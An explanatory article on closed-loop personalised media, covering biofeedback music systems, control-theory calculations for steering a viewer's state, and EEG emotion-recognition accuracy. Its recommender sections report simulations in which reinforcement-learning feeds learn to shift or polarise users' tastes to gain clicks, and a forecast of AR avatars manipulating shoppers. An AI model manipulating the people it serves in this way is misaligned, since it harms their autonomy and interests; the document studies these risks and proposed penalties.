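# Closed-loop personalised content: AI systems that measure a viewer's responses and generate content to change them

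## What a loop of measurement and generation consists of

Closed-loop personalised content is media that changes according to how its viewer or listener responds. A system measures a response (such as heart rate, brain activity, facial expression or a click), presents something, measures again, and uses the new measurement to choose what comes next. If the system also contains a generator, a model that produces images, music, video or text on demand, it can make new material to suit each measurement instead of choosing from a stock of finished items. Researchers have built such loops to relax people, to keep the operators of automated equipment alert and to make music more enjoyable. Social media and video feeds work on a related principle, using clicks and watch time as their measurements. A system that can move a person's state toward a goal might help treat anxiety or depression, but it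 might also serve someone else's goal at that person's expense.

### One cycle, part by part

Suppose a man clips a pulse sensor to his finger and asks for music that will lower his heart rate from 78 to 62 beats a minute.

The *sensor* shines light into his skin and records how much comes back, which varies with the blood that each heartbeat pushes through. Software turns this signal into an *estimate* of his heart rate: it discards the jolts caused by movement, counts the peaks over the last several seconds and arrives at 78. Inferring his state of mind from that number is less certain. The man wants to feel calm, but the system cannot measure calm directly, so it uses heart rate as a *proxy*. This can fail because the same reading can have different causes. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (Lin, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 papers on virtual and augmented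 reality systems that read bodily signals, points out that a raised heart rate may signal anxiety in a therapy session and excitement in a game. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* (Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade, 2016) sets out two requirements for any such measure: it must be sensitive enough to register changes in the state, and specific enough that other influences do not move it as well.

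The *target* is 62. The *controller* compares the estimate with the target and decides what to change. A simple rule would be to play music slightly slower than the man's heart, but never slower than the target:

tempo = max(62, 0.95 × heart rate)

At 78 beats a minute, the rule gives a tempo of 74. Music therapists call this approach the iso principle. Goldschmidt (2020), in *Investigating the Iso Principle*, describes it as matching some element of the music to a client's present bodily state, then changing that element to lead the client to a different state. The rule depends on the system's purpose. *Effects of Interactive Music Tempo with Heart Rate Feedback on Physio-Psychological Responses* describes a system for basketball players that speeds the music up as the heart speeds up. Once a player passes 80% of maximum heart rate, however, the music runs slower than the heart, which the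 designers hoped would relieve fatigue.

The *generator* receives the number 74 and composes the next bars at that tempo. *AffectMachine-Pop* (2025) describes one such program, which writes pop music in real time. The tempo ranges from 36 to 130 beats a minute, depending on a setting for how activated the music should sound. The program picks a new strumming pattern at the start of each bar and thins out the percussion as the setting goes down.

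The next step is the *new response*. A minute later the man's heart rate is 75, so the controller sets the target tempo to 71. When his heart rate reaches 65, the tempo settles at 62. If the phone rings and his heart rate jumps to 85, the tempo rises to 81 and then starts to fall again.

All of this depends on slower music slowing the heart, and the evidence for that is mixed. The review *Auditory stimuli and heart rate variability* associates slow music with a lower heart rate and fast music with a higher one, and an experiment in *What you listen to makes a difference* found that music with a slow beat lowered heart rate relative to silence in 21 people. But *Rhythmic Entrainment of Heart Rate as a Mechanism for Musical Emotion Induction* describes earlier results on whether the heartbeat adjusts to a rhythm as mixed, perhaps because of problems of method. The heart of someone who has just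 sat down also slows whatever is playing. The rule above would then lower the tempo to follow the heart rate, so the two would fall together even if the music had no effect.

### Signals and scales

Much of this research describes emotion on two scales. *Valence* is how pleasant a feeling is, and *arousal* is how activated the person is. Contentment is pleasant and low in arousal, while terror is unpleasant and high in arousal. The scales give a controller two numbers to use, though they do not capture everything that distinguishes one emotion from another.

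*Skin conductance* is how easily a weak current passes across the skin. It rises with sweating, which rises with arousal, so it is a common proxy for arousal. It carries little information about valence, since palms sweat in both fear and delight. *EEG*, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It picks up changes within fractions of a second but locates them poorly. Researchers usually divide the signal into frequency bands: theta (roughly 4 to 7 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (above that). *fMRI*, or functional magnetic resonance imaging, locates activity much more precisely by tracking oxygen in the blood, but blood oxygen changes several seconds after the activity, and the person has to lie in a scanner. It therefore suits loops that run in rounds, in which researchers record responses, fit a model to them, make new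 stimuli and scan again.

### Closing the loop and generating content are separate choices

A loop is closed if what a person sees or hears next depends on how they responded to what came before. Content is generative if a system makes it instead of selecting existing material. People often confuse these two properties. Jin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions*, insists on keeping them separate. Some systems have both properties, some have only one or the other, and some have neither.

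*A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that generates music from a listener's EEG, recorded with a 14-channel headset. Every half second, software estimates how closely the latest four seconds of signal resemble patterns recorded while the same listener heard happy and sad music. It uses this estimate to set two values, valence and arousal, each between 0 and 1. Arousal controls the speed, number and loudness of the notes, so that a note at full arousal lasts half as long as at zero. Valence controls pitch and harmony, through seven musical modes ordered from dark to bright. The listener reacts to the music, and the software updates both values from the new EEG signal. During the three minutes of calibration, the same generator plays preset excerpts that don't depend on the listener's EEG, so the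 system runs first in an open loop and then in a closed one.

A closed loop does not have to generate content. In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from inside the ear and used it to re-rank 7,225 existing songs while the person listened. A loop can also respond with something other than media. *Calmables* (Zitz, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring that reads the pulse, a phone that compares heart rate with a threshold, and an earpiece that responds with infrared warmth.

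Generative content in an open loop is also common. Jin's review includes an experiment that composed music from each participant's resting EEG and then simply played it back. In another, AI-generated music adapted continuously to road conditions in a driving simulator. This was still an open loop, even though the music kept changing, because the changes depended on the road and not on the driver.

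The last combination, neither closed nor generative, includes ordinary playlists and some systems that look more modern. *Democratizing Music Therapy* (2026) describes a system that averages a person's heart rate over a recording session and has a language model choose from 26 existing tracks. For relaxation, the chosen track has a tempo at or just below the person's resting heart rate. The choice is personalised, but it is based on an average taken beforehand, and the system has no step for correcting it if the track doesn't relax the listener.

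Systems with both properties are rare in the experimental literature. Of the 21 music studies that Jin reviewed, ten closed the loop and three used a trained generative model. Only one did both, with 20 healthy participants. (Jin counts rule-based composition separately, so a generator like Ehrlich's would not fall among the three.)

### Bodies and clicks, seconds and weeks

The examples so far are mostly *physiological loops*, which use bodily signals as feedback. A *behavioural loop* uses signals from what the viewer does, such as clicks, skips, watch time, replies and ratings. Bodily signals require a device and the wearer's cooperation, but they arrive continuously and without any deliberate act. Ordinary use of a service produces clicks and watch time, so an operator can collect them from millions of people without sensors. Both kinds of signal are proxies. Watch time, for example, may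 reflect enjoyment or a habit that the viewer regrets.

Loops also differ in speed. Ehrlich's music can change within seconds, while a loop that adjusts between sessions may take days to complete a cycle. Jin cites a 12-week trial with 500 students in which a system adjusted music from session to session using physiological signals and each student's usage logs.

Recommender feeds typically have a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, skipping a video changes what the same viewer sees next in that sitting. In the slow loop, the operator retrains the system over days and weeks on the pooled behaviour of all its users, so what a viewer sees also depends on how other users responded to similar things. The retrained system can use the behaviour of similar people to predict what will hold a viewer's attention before she has reacted to anything. The slow loop is harder to study from outside.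 An experimenter with a headset can break a fast loop by disconnecting one person's signal from the content, but testing the slow loop requires control over how the operator trains its models.

### Who sets the target

In the relaxation example, the listener picked the number. In therapy a clinician might pick it, and often the designer does. Ewing and colleagues built a version of Tetris that read the player's EEG and made the game harder when the player seemed bored, easier when the player seemed overloaded, and otherwise left it alone. Those rules reflect a view of what a good game is, and the player took no part in writing them. The operator of a commercial feed may choose watch time or the click-through rate, the share of ad appearances that end in a click.

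The same system can be set to raise or lower a response. Kondoh and colleagues used one to build a playlist that would increase a participant's pleasure, then reversed it for comparison, so that it looked for music the participant would enjoy less. Both versions used the same songs, earpiece and method of decoding pleasure, so participants could have told them apart only by the music. The 20 participants gave the first playlist a mean pleasure rating of 69 out of 100 and the second 49.

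In *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Symbiotic Human-Computer Interaction*, Fairclough (2015) described an emerging technology that can both monitor and affect its user's psychology. Fairclough listed damage to the user's skills, self-knowledge and autonomy among its risks. Autonomy is most obviously at stake when the operator sets the target and the viewer does not know what it is, but a person can also give up too much control to a loop that does exactly what they asked.

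### Where the pieces came from

The composer Alvin Lucier created an early loop between brain and sound in 1965, when he performed a piece in which his EEG triggered percussion instruments. NASA developed an engineering version in the 1990s because it was concerned that people who supervise automated flight decks stop paying attention.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, connected a person's EEG to a task that could run by hand or automatically. Under negative feedback, which counteracts deviations, the system returns work to the operator when engagement falls and takes work away when it rises. Under positive feedback, it does the reverse and amplifies the change. The team used this contrast to test EEG measures of engagement. A measure that tracks engagement should make the loop stable under negative feedback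 and unstable under positive feedback, while a measure unrelated to engagement should do neither. The best measure they tested was beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power. Ewing and colleagues credit this NASA work with setting the blueprint for later "biocybernetic" loops, including their own.

In the same year, *Affective Computing*, by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named a wider field and defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion. Recommender systems developed separately. The first ones, in the 1990s, predicted a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Later feeds learned from clicks and watch time, which users supply without being asked.

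For a long time the generator was the weak part of the loop. A system could read a signal every second but could do little in response beyond changing the volume, the speed of a game or the song. Rule-based composing systems such as Ehrlich's removed that limit for simple music. Diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators, widened the range of content, and by the end of 2023 fast versions could produce a picture in under a second. *BREATH* (2025) combines a diffusion model for music with a radar that measures heart and breathing rates without touching the person. In its trials, a slow pulse and slow breathing led to a calm melody for the erhu, a Chinese fiddle. This showed that bodily signals can steer a generator, but a full loop also requires the melody to change the body. In auditory neuroscience, *From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory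 Neuroscience* (Li and He, 2026) still presents the move from choosing music by brain signals to generating it in real time as a possibility to develop.

### Three questions for the evidence

A study can show clearly that the measured variable changed but leave open whether the person's actual state changed with it, and whether the change came from the feedback or from the generation. A small experiment on breathing is an example.

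Leslie, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering Music to Slow Breathing and Invite Relaxed Physiology*, had 19 people do a demanding reaction-time task while ambient music swelled and faded like breath. One version swelled six times a minute for everybody. A second ran at 75% of each person's own breathing rate, measured once at the start. A third followed the person's breathing live. The participants believed the music was meant to relieve boredom. Their breathing slowed with all three versions.

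It is less certain that people became calmer. Slow breathing is associated with calm but isn't a direct measure of it, and skin conductance, a partial check, differed reliably from the silent condition only with the second version. The silent block always came first, so some of the change may be due to people settling in.

The version that personalised the music once and then stopped adjusting it had the largest effect, so a live signal is not necessarily better than a good setting chosen in advance. This result does not count against closed loops in general, because the live version had no target. It only matched the music to the listener's breathing and did not try to change that breathing. Kondoh and colleagues also found no statistically significant benefit from live updates to their pleasure-raising playlist, which scored 69 with live EEG updates and 60 without them in a study of 20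 people.

The cleanest way to test whether the feedback contributes to an effect is a *yoked control*, in which a participant receives feedback recorded from someone else, so the content is similar but doesn't respond to the participant. To test whether the generator contributes, a study would have to compare a loop that makes new material with the same loop choosing among existing recordings. None of the 21 studies in Jin's review made that comparison.

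## What control theory and incentive models predict

Laboratory loops have had modest goals, such as slower breathing or a more enjoyable playlist. A larger claim is that anyone who can both read a person's state and choose what that person sees could steer their opinions and desires in the same way, by treating the task as an optimisation problem. This claim uses control theory from engineering closely enough that it can be worked through with numbers.

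### Reading the state and choosing the information

François Chollet, then a machine learning engineer at Google, set out his concerns about AI in March 2018, first in a Twitter thread and a week later in an essay called *What Worries Me About AI*. Facebook had just admitted that the data firm Cambridge Analytica improperly acquired information on 50 million people. Nautilus reported in *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) that Chollet found the loss of privacy less worrying than Facebook's use of "digital information consumption as a psychological control vector".

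His reasoning runs as follows. A social network records what people read, click and write, which gives its operator a running estimate of their state of mind. The operator also decides what they see next. With both, the operator can predict how a person would respond to each available item, show the one that should bring the person closest to some goal, observe the response, and repeat. In symbols, the operator chooses the content *c* that minimises the expected value of

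(next state given *c* − target)²

The formula is the same whether the state is a room's temperature or someone's opinion of a tax.

In Chollet's own illustration, an operator influences a user's political opinion without generating any content, by choosing who sees the user's post. The operator can strengthen the opinion by showing the post to people who agree, so that the user collects likes, or weaken it by showing the post to opponents, whose attacks may make the user think twice about posting it again. He accepted that the feeds at the time maximised engagement and had no political goal.

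He also thought that almost none of this applied to his employer, Google. That is hard to accept, because Google owns YouTube, whose feed meets both of his conditions. Fil Menczer, an informatics professor at Indiana University, told Nautilus that both search engines and social media try to predict what people will find engaging.

Louis Rosenberg, chief scientist at Unanimous AI, extended the argument to systems that talk. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) described a four-step cycle in which a system influences a person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. He noted that people usually call this a conversation and that good salespeople do it routinely. He then drew the cycle as a thermostat system, with the person in place of the house, cameras and microphones in place of the thermometer, and a sponsor's objective in place of the temperature setting.

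Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, imagines a man in a coffeehouse wearing augmented reality glasses. While he is looking elsewhere, the glasses draw a couple at the next table. He thinks he is eavesdropping on real people as they chat and then start praising their new car. His attention rises when they mention the engine, so they talk more about performance. It drops when they mention the sound system, so they stop discussing it.

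Human salespeople already read faces and adjust, but Rosenberg argues that software could detect expressions too faint for people to notice and could store which arguments worked on a particular customer last time. The customer would learn nothing from an avatar's face, because its expressions are fabricated. These are forecasts, and neither paper measures whether anyone's beliefs changed. The thermostat comparison is also incomplete, because a heater always warms a house, whereas an argument can put a customer off.

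In a separate essay, Rosenberg (2026) distinguishes tools, such as a bicycle, from prosthetics, such as a device that speaks into the wearer's ear. A bicycle turns the rider's effort into more speed. The device also takes input from its wearer, but its output affects the wearer and so changes the next input. He would ban most uses of such loops for persuasion.

Chollet's and Rosenberg's arguments share a set of premises:

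1. The system can estimate the state that the operator wants to change. This is empirical, and a heartbeat is much easier to estimate than a belief.
2. Content moves that state, and the system can work out in which direction for this particular person. This is empirical, and I would expect most of the disagreement to be here.
3. The system controls a large enough share of what reaches the person, compared with friends, work and other media. Empirical, and very different for a news feed and a pair of glasses.
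4. The change lasts, or the system can keep renewing it. Empirical.
5. Someone sets a target that the person would not have chosen, or a training objective has the same effect. Empirical, though about companies and governments more than about viewers.
6. Given all this, measuring and adjusting gets closer to the target than a plan fixed in advance. This one is mathematical, and it holds only within limits on noise and delay.

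### The sixth premise, with numbers

Suppose a video app tries to raise a viewer's arousal from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale. Its controller sets the intensity of each clip in units, which might stand for faster cuts or louder music. The controller is programmed with an estimate that one unit raises arousal by 0.5 points. That may be right for the average viewer, but one unit raises this viewer's arousal by only 0.25 points.

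A fixed plan uses 20 / 0.5 = 40 units. These raise her arousal by 10 points instead of 20, leaving an error of 10 points.

A closed loop starts with the same clip. It then measures her arousal at 50, 10 points short of the target, and orders 20 more units, which add 5. As the loop repeats, the error falls from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The controller's figure of 0.5 stays wrong, but this hardly matters because each clip halves the remaining error. The main attraction of feedback for someone who wants to influence strangers is that it works even with a poor model of the person.

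The tolerance has limits. Let *c* be the share of the error that each clip actually removes, here 0.5. If the viewer were more than twice as responsive as assumed, *c* would exceed 2, each correction would overshoot by more than the error it was correcting, and her arousal would swing ever more widely. If loud clips bored her, *c* would be negative. At −0.5, the error would grow from 20 to 30 to 45, because the controller would keep responding with louder clips.

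So far the readings have been exact. Now let each one be off by a random amount *n* with standard deviation *s*. The controller corrects the error it reads, *e* + *n*, so the next error is

*e*′ = *e* − *c*(*e* + *n*) = (1 − *c*)*e* − *cn*

The starting error fades away, but fresh noise enters with every clip. The variance *V* of the error settles where *V* = (1 − *c*)²*V* + *c*²*s*², which gives a standard deviation of

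*s* × √(*c* / (2 − *c*))

For *c* = 0.5 this is about 0.58*s*. With a poor sensor, say *s* = 20, the error settles at a standard deviation of 11.5, slightly more than the fixed plan's error of 10, because the controller keeps correcting errors that exist only in the readings.

If each clip removes only a tenth of the error, the figure falls to about 0.23*s*, or 4.6. (A controller that still assumes 0.5 has to aim for a fifth to achieve a tenth.) But the average error then falls by only 10% per clip, so it takes 14 clips to get below 5. If the starting value is known reliably, the controller can combine the two methods by playing the fixed plan's 40 units first and making small corrections afterwards, which gets the average error below 5 in eight clips.

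A feed can work with a bad sensor by making more corrections, since fourteen thirty-second clips take only seven minutes. This is much less practical for slow targets such as voting intentions. An operator who wanted to shift them and could measure them only by a monthly survey would need more than a year for the same fourteen corrections.

### Fading, habituation and delay

The example assumes, probably wrongly, that arousal stays where the last clip left it and that the viewer's response never changes.

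Suppose the viewer loses a quarter of any rise above 40 between clips. Even with perfect readings, the loop that corrects half the error now stalls at 53.3, where each clip adds 3.3 points and the same amount fades before the next. Engineers deal with this by adding up past errors and raising the dose for as long as a shortfall persists.

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response with repetition. If the viewer's response drops from 0.25 points per unit to 0.125, the stalled loop slips from 53.3 to 50. A controller that holds her at 60 must replace the 5 points that fade between clips, which takes 20 units per clip at first and 40 once she has habituated. This kind of loop can therefore escalate without anyone deciding that it should. I think a generator might slow habituation by supplying unfamiliar material, which a fixed library eventually runs out of, but only an experiment could show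 whether it does.

*Delay* causes a different problem. Suppose each reading describes her state one clip ago. Correcting half the error then produces errors of 20, 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5 and 0. Arousal overshoots to 65 before it comes back, because the controller is still responding to a shortfall that the previous clip removed. The largest correction that avoids growing swings drops from 2 times the measured error without a delay to 1 times with a delay of one clip, and to about 0.45 times with a delay of three. With a three-clip delay, correcting half the error, which worked well before, sends arousal back and forth in ever wider swings.

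Delay, like noise, requires smaller corrections, which slow the loop, but fading and habituation make a slow loop less effective. A physiological loop might face all four problems at once. Finding out whether any setting works for a given person, signal and type of content requires measuring all four, because theory does not supply their values.

### How a reward for engagement can change tastes

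In the arousal example, someone set the target at 60. A commercial feed usually has no such target, but a system trained to get clicks or watch time can still change its viewers, and a small model shows why.

A viewer clicks on 40% of the gardening videos he sees and 30% of the videos about celebrity feuds. Each feud video he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to 80%. Gardening videos have no such effect. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click always shows him gardening videos and gets an average of 12 clicks over 30 videos.

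A system trained to maximise total clicks over all 30 videos does better by showing feuds. The first few feud videos get fewer clicks than gardening videos would have, but the two strategies draw level at the fifth video, and by the thirtieth the feuds have received 21.25 clicks. Training strengthens whichever sequence gets more clicks, so the system can learn to change the viewer's tastes without an instruction to do so or any concept of taste.

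Whether the viewer is worse off depends on which of his tastes we use to judge. He had a very good evening by his new tastes, but by his original ones, 30 feud videos were worth 9 clicks and 30 gardening videos were worth 12. Engagement figures can't settle which tastes should count, because they are always based on his current ones.

The result depends heavily on the 5 points, a number I made up. If each video shifted his taste by only half a point, the feud strategy wouldn't catch up until the 41st video, so a system with a 30-video horizon would stick to gardening. The weaker the effect, the longer the horizon needed to make changing his taste worthwhile, and if his taste for feuds wears off overnight, it may never be worthwhile.

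Companies do reward long-term engagement in practice, as the model assumes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that the image-sharing service Pinterest uses on several parts of its platform. The system rewards recommendations that lead to deeper sessions and to uses beyond a person's established interests, and it raised measures of engagement and retention in randomised tests. Encouraging new interests may be good for users, who often want to discover things.

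### Two simulations of recommenders

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two general reasons why some tastes are more valuable to a recommender than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, or they may be stronger and so produce more engagement. The team simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Users valued an item more the closer its direction was to their taste. All users started near 130 degrees and drifted toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. In certain regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to please.

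The team compared a short-horizon recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one trained by *reinforcement learning*, a method that tries actions and strengthens those that lead to more reward over time. The reinforcement learning recommender moved users away from their original tastes and made their tastes more alike. The short-horizon recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less.

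To judge such shifts, the team asked how much value the users' choices would have had under their initial tastes, and under the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The team called the changes under a random feed "natural" shifts. The penalised versions of each recommender had to score well on both measures and on value under the users' actual tastes, with all three weighted equally.

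| Recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues | Engagement, by current tastes | Same choices, by starting tastes | Same choices, by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would have given a slightly negative value. With the penalty, users chose things that their earlier selves would have valued positively, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this fall as slight, but it is about 30%, and I doubt that a company that depends on advertising would agree with them.

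In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use a causal diagram to show two routes from a recommendation to reward. On the intended route, the user likes the item and clicks. On the other, the item changes the user's opinions, which the recommender does not observe directly, and the changed opinions lead to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of the second route *user tampering*. Under their counterfactual test, a system exploits tampering if it has learned to recommend something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations could not affect opinions.

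Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation recommends 30 items to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Showing partisan users an item from the opposing side makes them more likely, on average, to click on their own side's items afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

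The learning algorithm found a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out sources to identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed partisan users the side they disliked, although they rarely clicked on it. In the second half, it showed them their own side and got the extra clicks. It did the same with partisan users who were not in its training. Centrists, whom the rule did not move, got content that suited them.

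A crude system that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned about as much reward as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the finding more worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative strategy when a comparable alternative existed. The similar reward could equally mean that manipulation added very little. We can't tell from this comparison which reading is right, because the crude system's ten random recommendations included some from the opposing side, which polarised its users a little too.

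### Proposed penalties and what they would penalise

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues propose requires an estimate of users' tastes, which no company can observe directly. They therefore trained a model to estimate them from 7,500 simulated histories, using only what a real platform would record: the items on offer and the choices users made. A recommender trained entirely against this model with the penalty still did far better on the three measures combined than one trained without the penalty (15.52 against 3.36). However, the model overestimated the combined score of the manipulative recommender from the table, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. Its estimates ranked the systems correctly, but an auditor relying on them would have underestimated the damage.

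Choosing the baseline is harder. Someone who discovers opera through a feed and comes to love it has moved away from their starting tastes, and perhaps from the tastes a random feed would have produced, so the recommender is penalised. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution. They list some shifts that they trust and treat the rest as suspect until someone has investigated them.

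As another remedy, Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding the system for the engagement that a separate model of the user's preferences would predict, instead of the engagement that actually occurs. The system then gains no reward from changing the user. But if a user takes up politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, the system will keep making recommendations based on her old preferences. Shortening the horizon is simpler, but the short-horizon recommender in the table still shifted users' tastes without planning to.

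In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) extend the concern beyond feeds to systems that try to give people what they intend. Changing a person's intention may be easier for such a system than fulfilling it. They conclude that designers should treat people's capacity to control their own future as a separate objective, and suggest hard limits on how far a system may influence people's values.

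### Where the models could be wrong

Researchers designed these simulated users to be movable. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. In the political simulation, the polarising effect was written into the code, and the tampering disappeared for users it did not apply to, such as the centrists. The simulations don't measure how movable real people are, but they show that if a recommender can move people in a profitable direction, ordinary training methods can teach it to do so, even if nobody intends it to.

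Simulated users are also passive, whereas real ones can leave. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that their opinions are drifting and cut back. Opinions run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). Someone who keeps using the platform as before ends up at

*ηx*₀ + (1 − *η*)*u*₀

where *x*₀ is the person's innate opinion, *u*₀ is the position toward which the recommendations pull, and *η* is the weight of the innate opinion. With *x*₀ = −0.2, *u*₀ = 0.8 and *η* = 0.7, mild opposition turns into mild support, at 0.1. A user who steadily reduces their use drifts back to −0.2, but eventually gives up the platform altogether. An adaptive user, who cuts back only when the drift passes a threshold, can keep it within a chosen bound and still get some enjoyment from the service. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender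 Systems*, extends the idea to networks in which friends' opinions matter too, and finds conditions under which the adaptive policy leaves a user better off than carrying on as before.

This defence works only for people who notice they are being steered. The man in the coffeehouse did not, and a person whose views have changed gradually may regard the new ones as entirely their own. A long horizon rewards a system for cultivating profitable tastes, but because people can leave, it also penalises tactics that make them quit. Optimising only for the next click carries no such penalty. Which of the two long-horizon effects is larger will vary by product.

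In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, an AI system changed people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Small pushes can accumulate if nothing opposes them. But if family, habit and other news undo a fixed share of the accumulated shift each day, the shift levels off. For a feed that pushes an opinion by 0.1 points a day on a 100-point scale, it levels off at 10 points if they undo 1% a day, and at 1 point, which a survey would struggle to detect, if they undo 10%. The size of the lasting shift therefore depends heavily on how quickly these influences undo it, and I know of no way to derive that rate from theory.

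It is hard to tell from field data whether a feed has changed a user's tastes or discovered them, because both leave similar traces. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the feed stayed different after the campaign ended. Users also remained more engaged, which was not the aim. The evidence links the lasting change to the recommender's learning more than to persuasion or novelty alone. The campaign may have given people new interests, or it may have brought out existing interests that the feed then served better. Clicks alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers would have to measure people's interests outside the feed, before and after the campaign.

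## How well machines can read a viewer's state

The calculations so far have treated sensor error as random noise, which a controller can average away by taking more readings. But sensors can also be wrong in the same direction every time, and more readings don't fix that. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) filmed 158 people watching emotional videos for *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*. Their software mistook some participants' eyebrow shape or make-up for sadness, and naturally large eyes for fear. A closed-loop system that made the same mistake while trying to cheer up a viewer would keep adjusting its content after the viewer was already happy.

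A sensor has to measure the physical signal correctly, and that signal has to indicate the state the loop is trying to change. Most sensors meet the first requirement much better than the second.

| Sensor | What it measures | What systems infer | What else moves the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on the face | Movements of facial muscles | Valence, specific emotions | Politeness, concentration, talking, face shape |
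| Microphone | Pitch, loudness and speed of speech | Arousal, sometimes valence | Background noise, a cold |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Emotion, attention, workload, drowsiness | Blinks, jaw muscles, loose electrodes |
| Pulse sensor | Blood flow under the skin | Arousal, stress | Exercise, caffeine, posture |
| Skin conductance sensor | Sweating | Arousal | Heat, exercise |
| Eye tracker | Gaze direction, pupil size, blinks | Attention, workload | Screen brightness |
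| Ordinary camera used for pulse | Tiny colour changes in the face | Arousal, stress | Lighting, head movement |
| App logs | Pauses, skips, replays, watch time | Interest, enjoyment | Interruptions, autoplay, falling asleep |

### How an EEG study reaches 100%

Published accuracies for reading emotion from EEG run from coin-flipping to nearly perfect. Much of the difference comes from how researchers divide their data.

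DEAP, a widely used public dataset, contains EEG from people who each watched 40 music videos and rated how they felt. Forty recordings per person is very little for machine learning, so researchers often cut each recording into short segments, then train a model on some segments and test it on the rest. If they assign segments at random, pieces of the same recording end up in both the training and test sets.

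*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that EEG segments recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the same background brain state. A model can therefore learn to identify which recording a segment came from and repeat the label that recording had in training, without detecting emotion.

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, used the DEAP dataset to measure how accuracy changes when segments of the same recording appear in both the training and test data. Their model told pleasant from unpleasant videos with about 53% accuracy when the recordings were uncut. When they cut each recording into six segments and split the segments randomly between training and testing, accuracy was over 90%, and with 60 segments it was nearly 100%. When they kept all segments of a recording in the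 same set, accuracy stayed near 52% however finely they cut. They then attached EEG sensors to a watermelon, gave the recordings random labels and saw a similar rise in accuracy.

Of 101 DEAP papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 58 appeared to have split their segments wrongly, and nearly 87% appeared to have at least one of four errors. Some papers described their methods vaguely, so the exact share is uncertain. *Sneaky emotions* reports the same range from a separate experiment, in which the same model scored from about 50% to nearly 90% depending on how the data were split.

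Scores can also rise because researchers usually save many versions of a model during training and report the best. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, increased the number of saved versions from five to 80. One model's score rose by 6.2 percentage points on the recordings used to choose the best version, but did not improve on other recordings from the same session. When they trained and tested on separate sessions, part of the gain did carry over.

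### New people and new videos

A model trained on one person's EEG usually does much worse on another person's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-Style Input Representations for EEG*, split the DEAP dataset by whole recordings, which avoids the watermelon problem of training and testing on parts of the same recording. Their model distinguished high from low arousal with 74.1% accuracy when it had trained on the same person's other recordings, but with only 58.9% accuracy on people it had not trained on.

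Even 58.9% overstates performance, because about 59% of the segments were labelled "high" and a program that always answered "high" would have done equally well. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the scores on high and low segments, so guessing scores 50%. The best balanced accuracy on new people, among all the models Zhang and colleagues tried, was 51.6%.

People's EEG differs for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as skull thickness and the fit of the cap. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, EEG segments from the same person formed tight clusters, while the patients and the healthy volunteers were hard to tell apart as groups. A short calibration with each wearer helps because it lets the model learn that person's patterns.

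*Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested four well-known models on people whose data they had not been trained on, using six datasets. On DEAP, the best model scored 57% for arousal and 53% for valence, while a trivial program that always gave the most common answer scored 59% and 57%. The best model did beat the trivial program on SEED, a dataset with three categories of film clip (positive, neutral and negative), by 55% to 34%.

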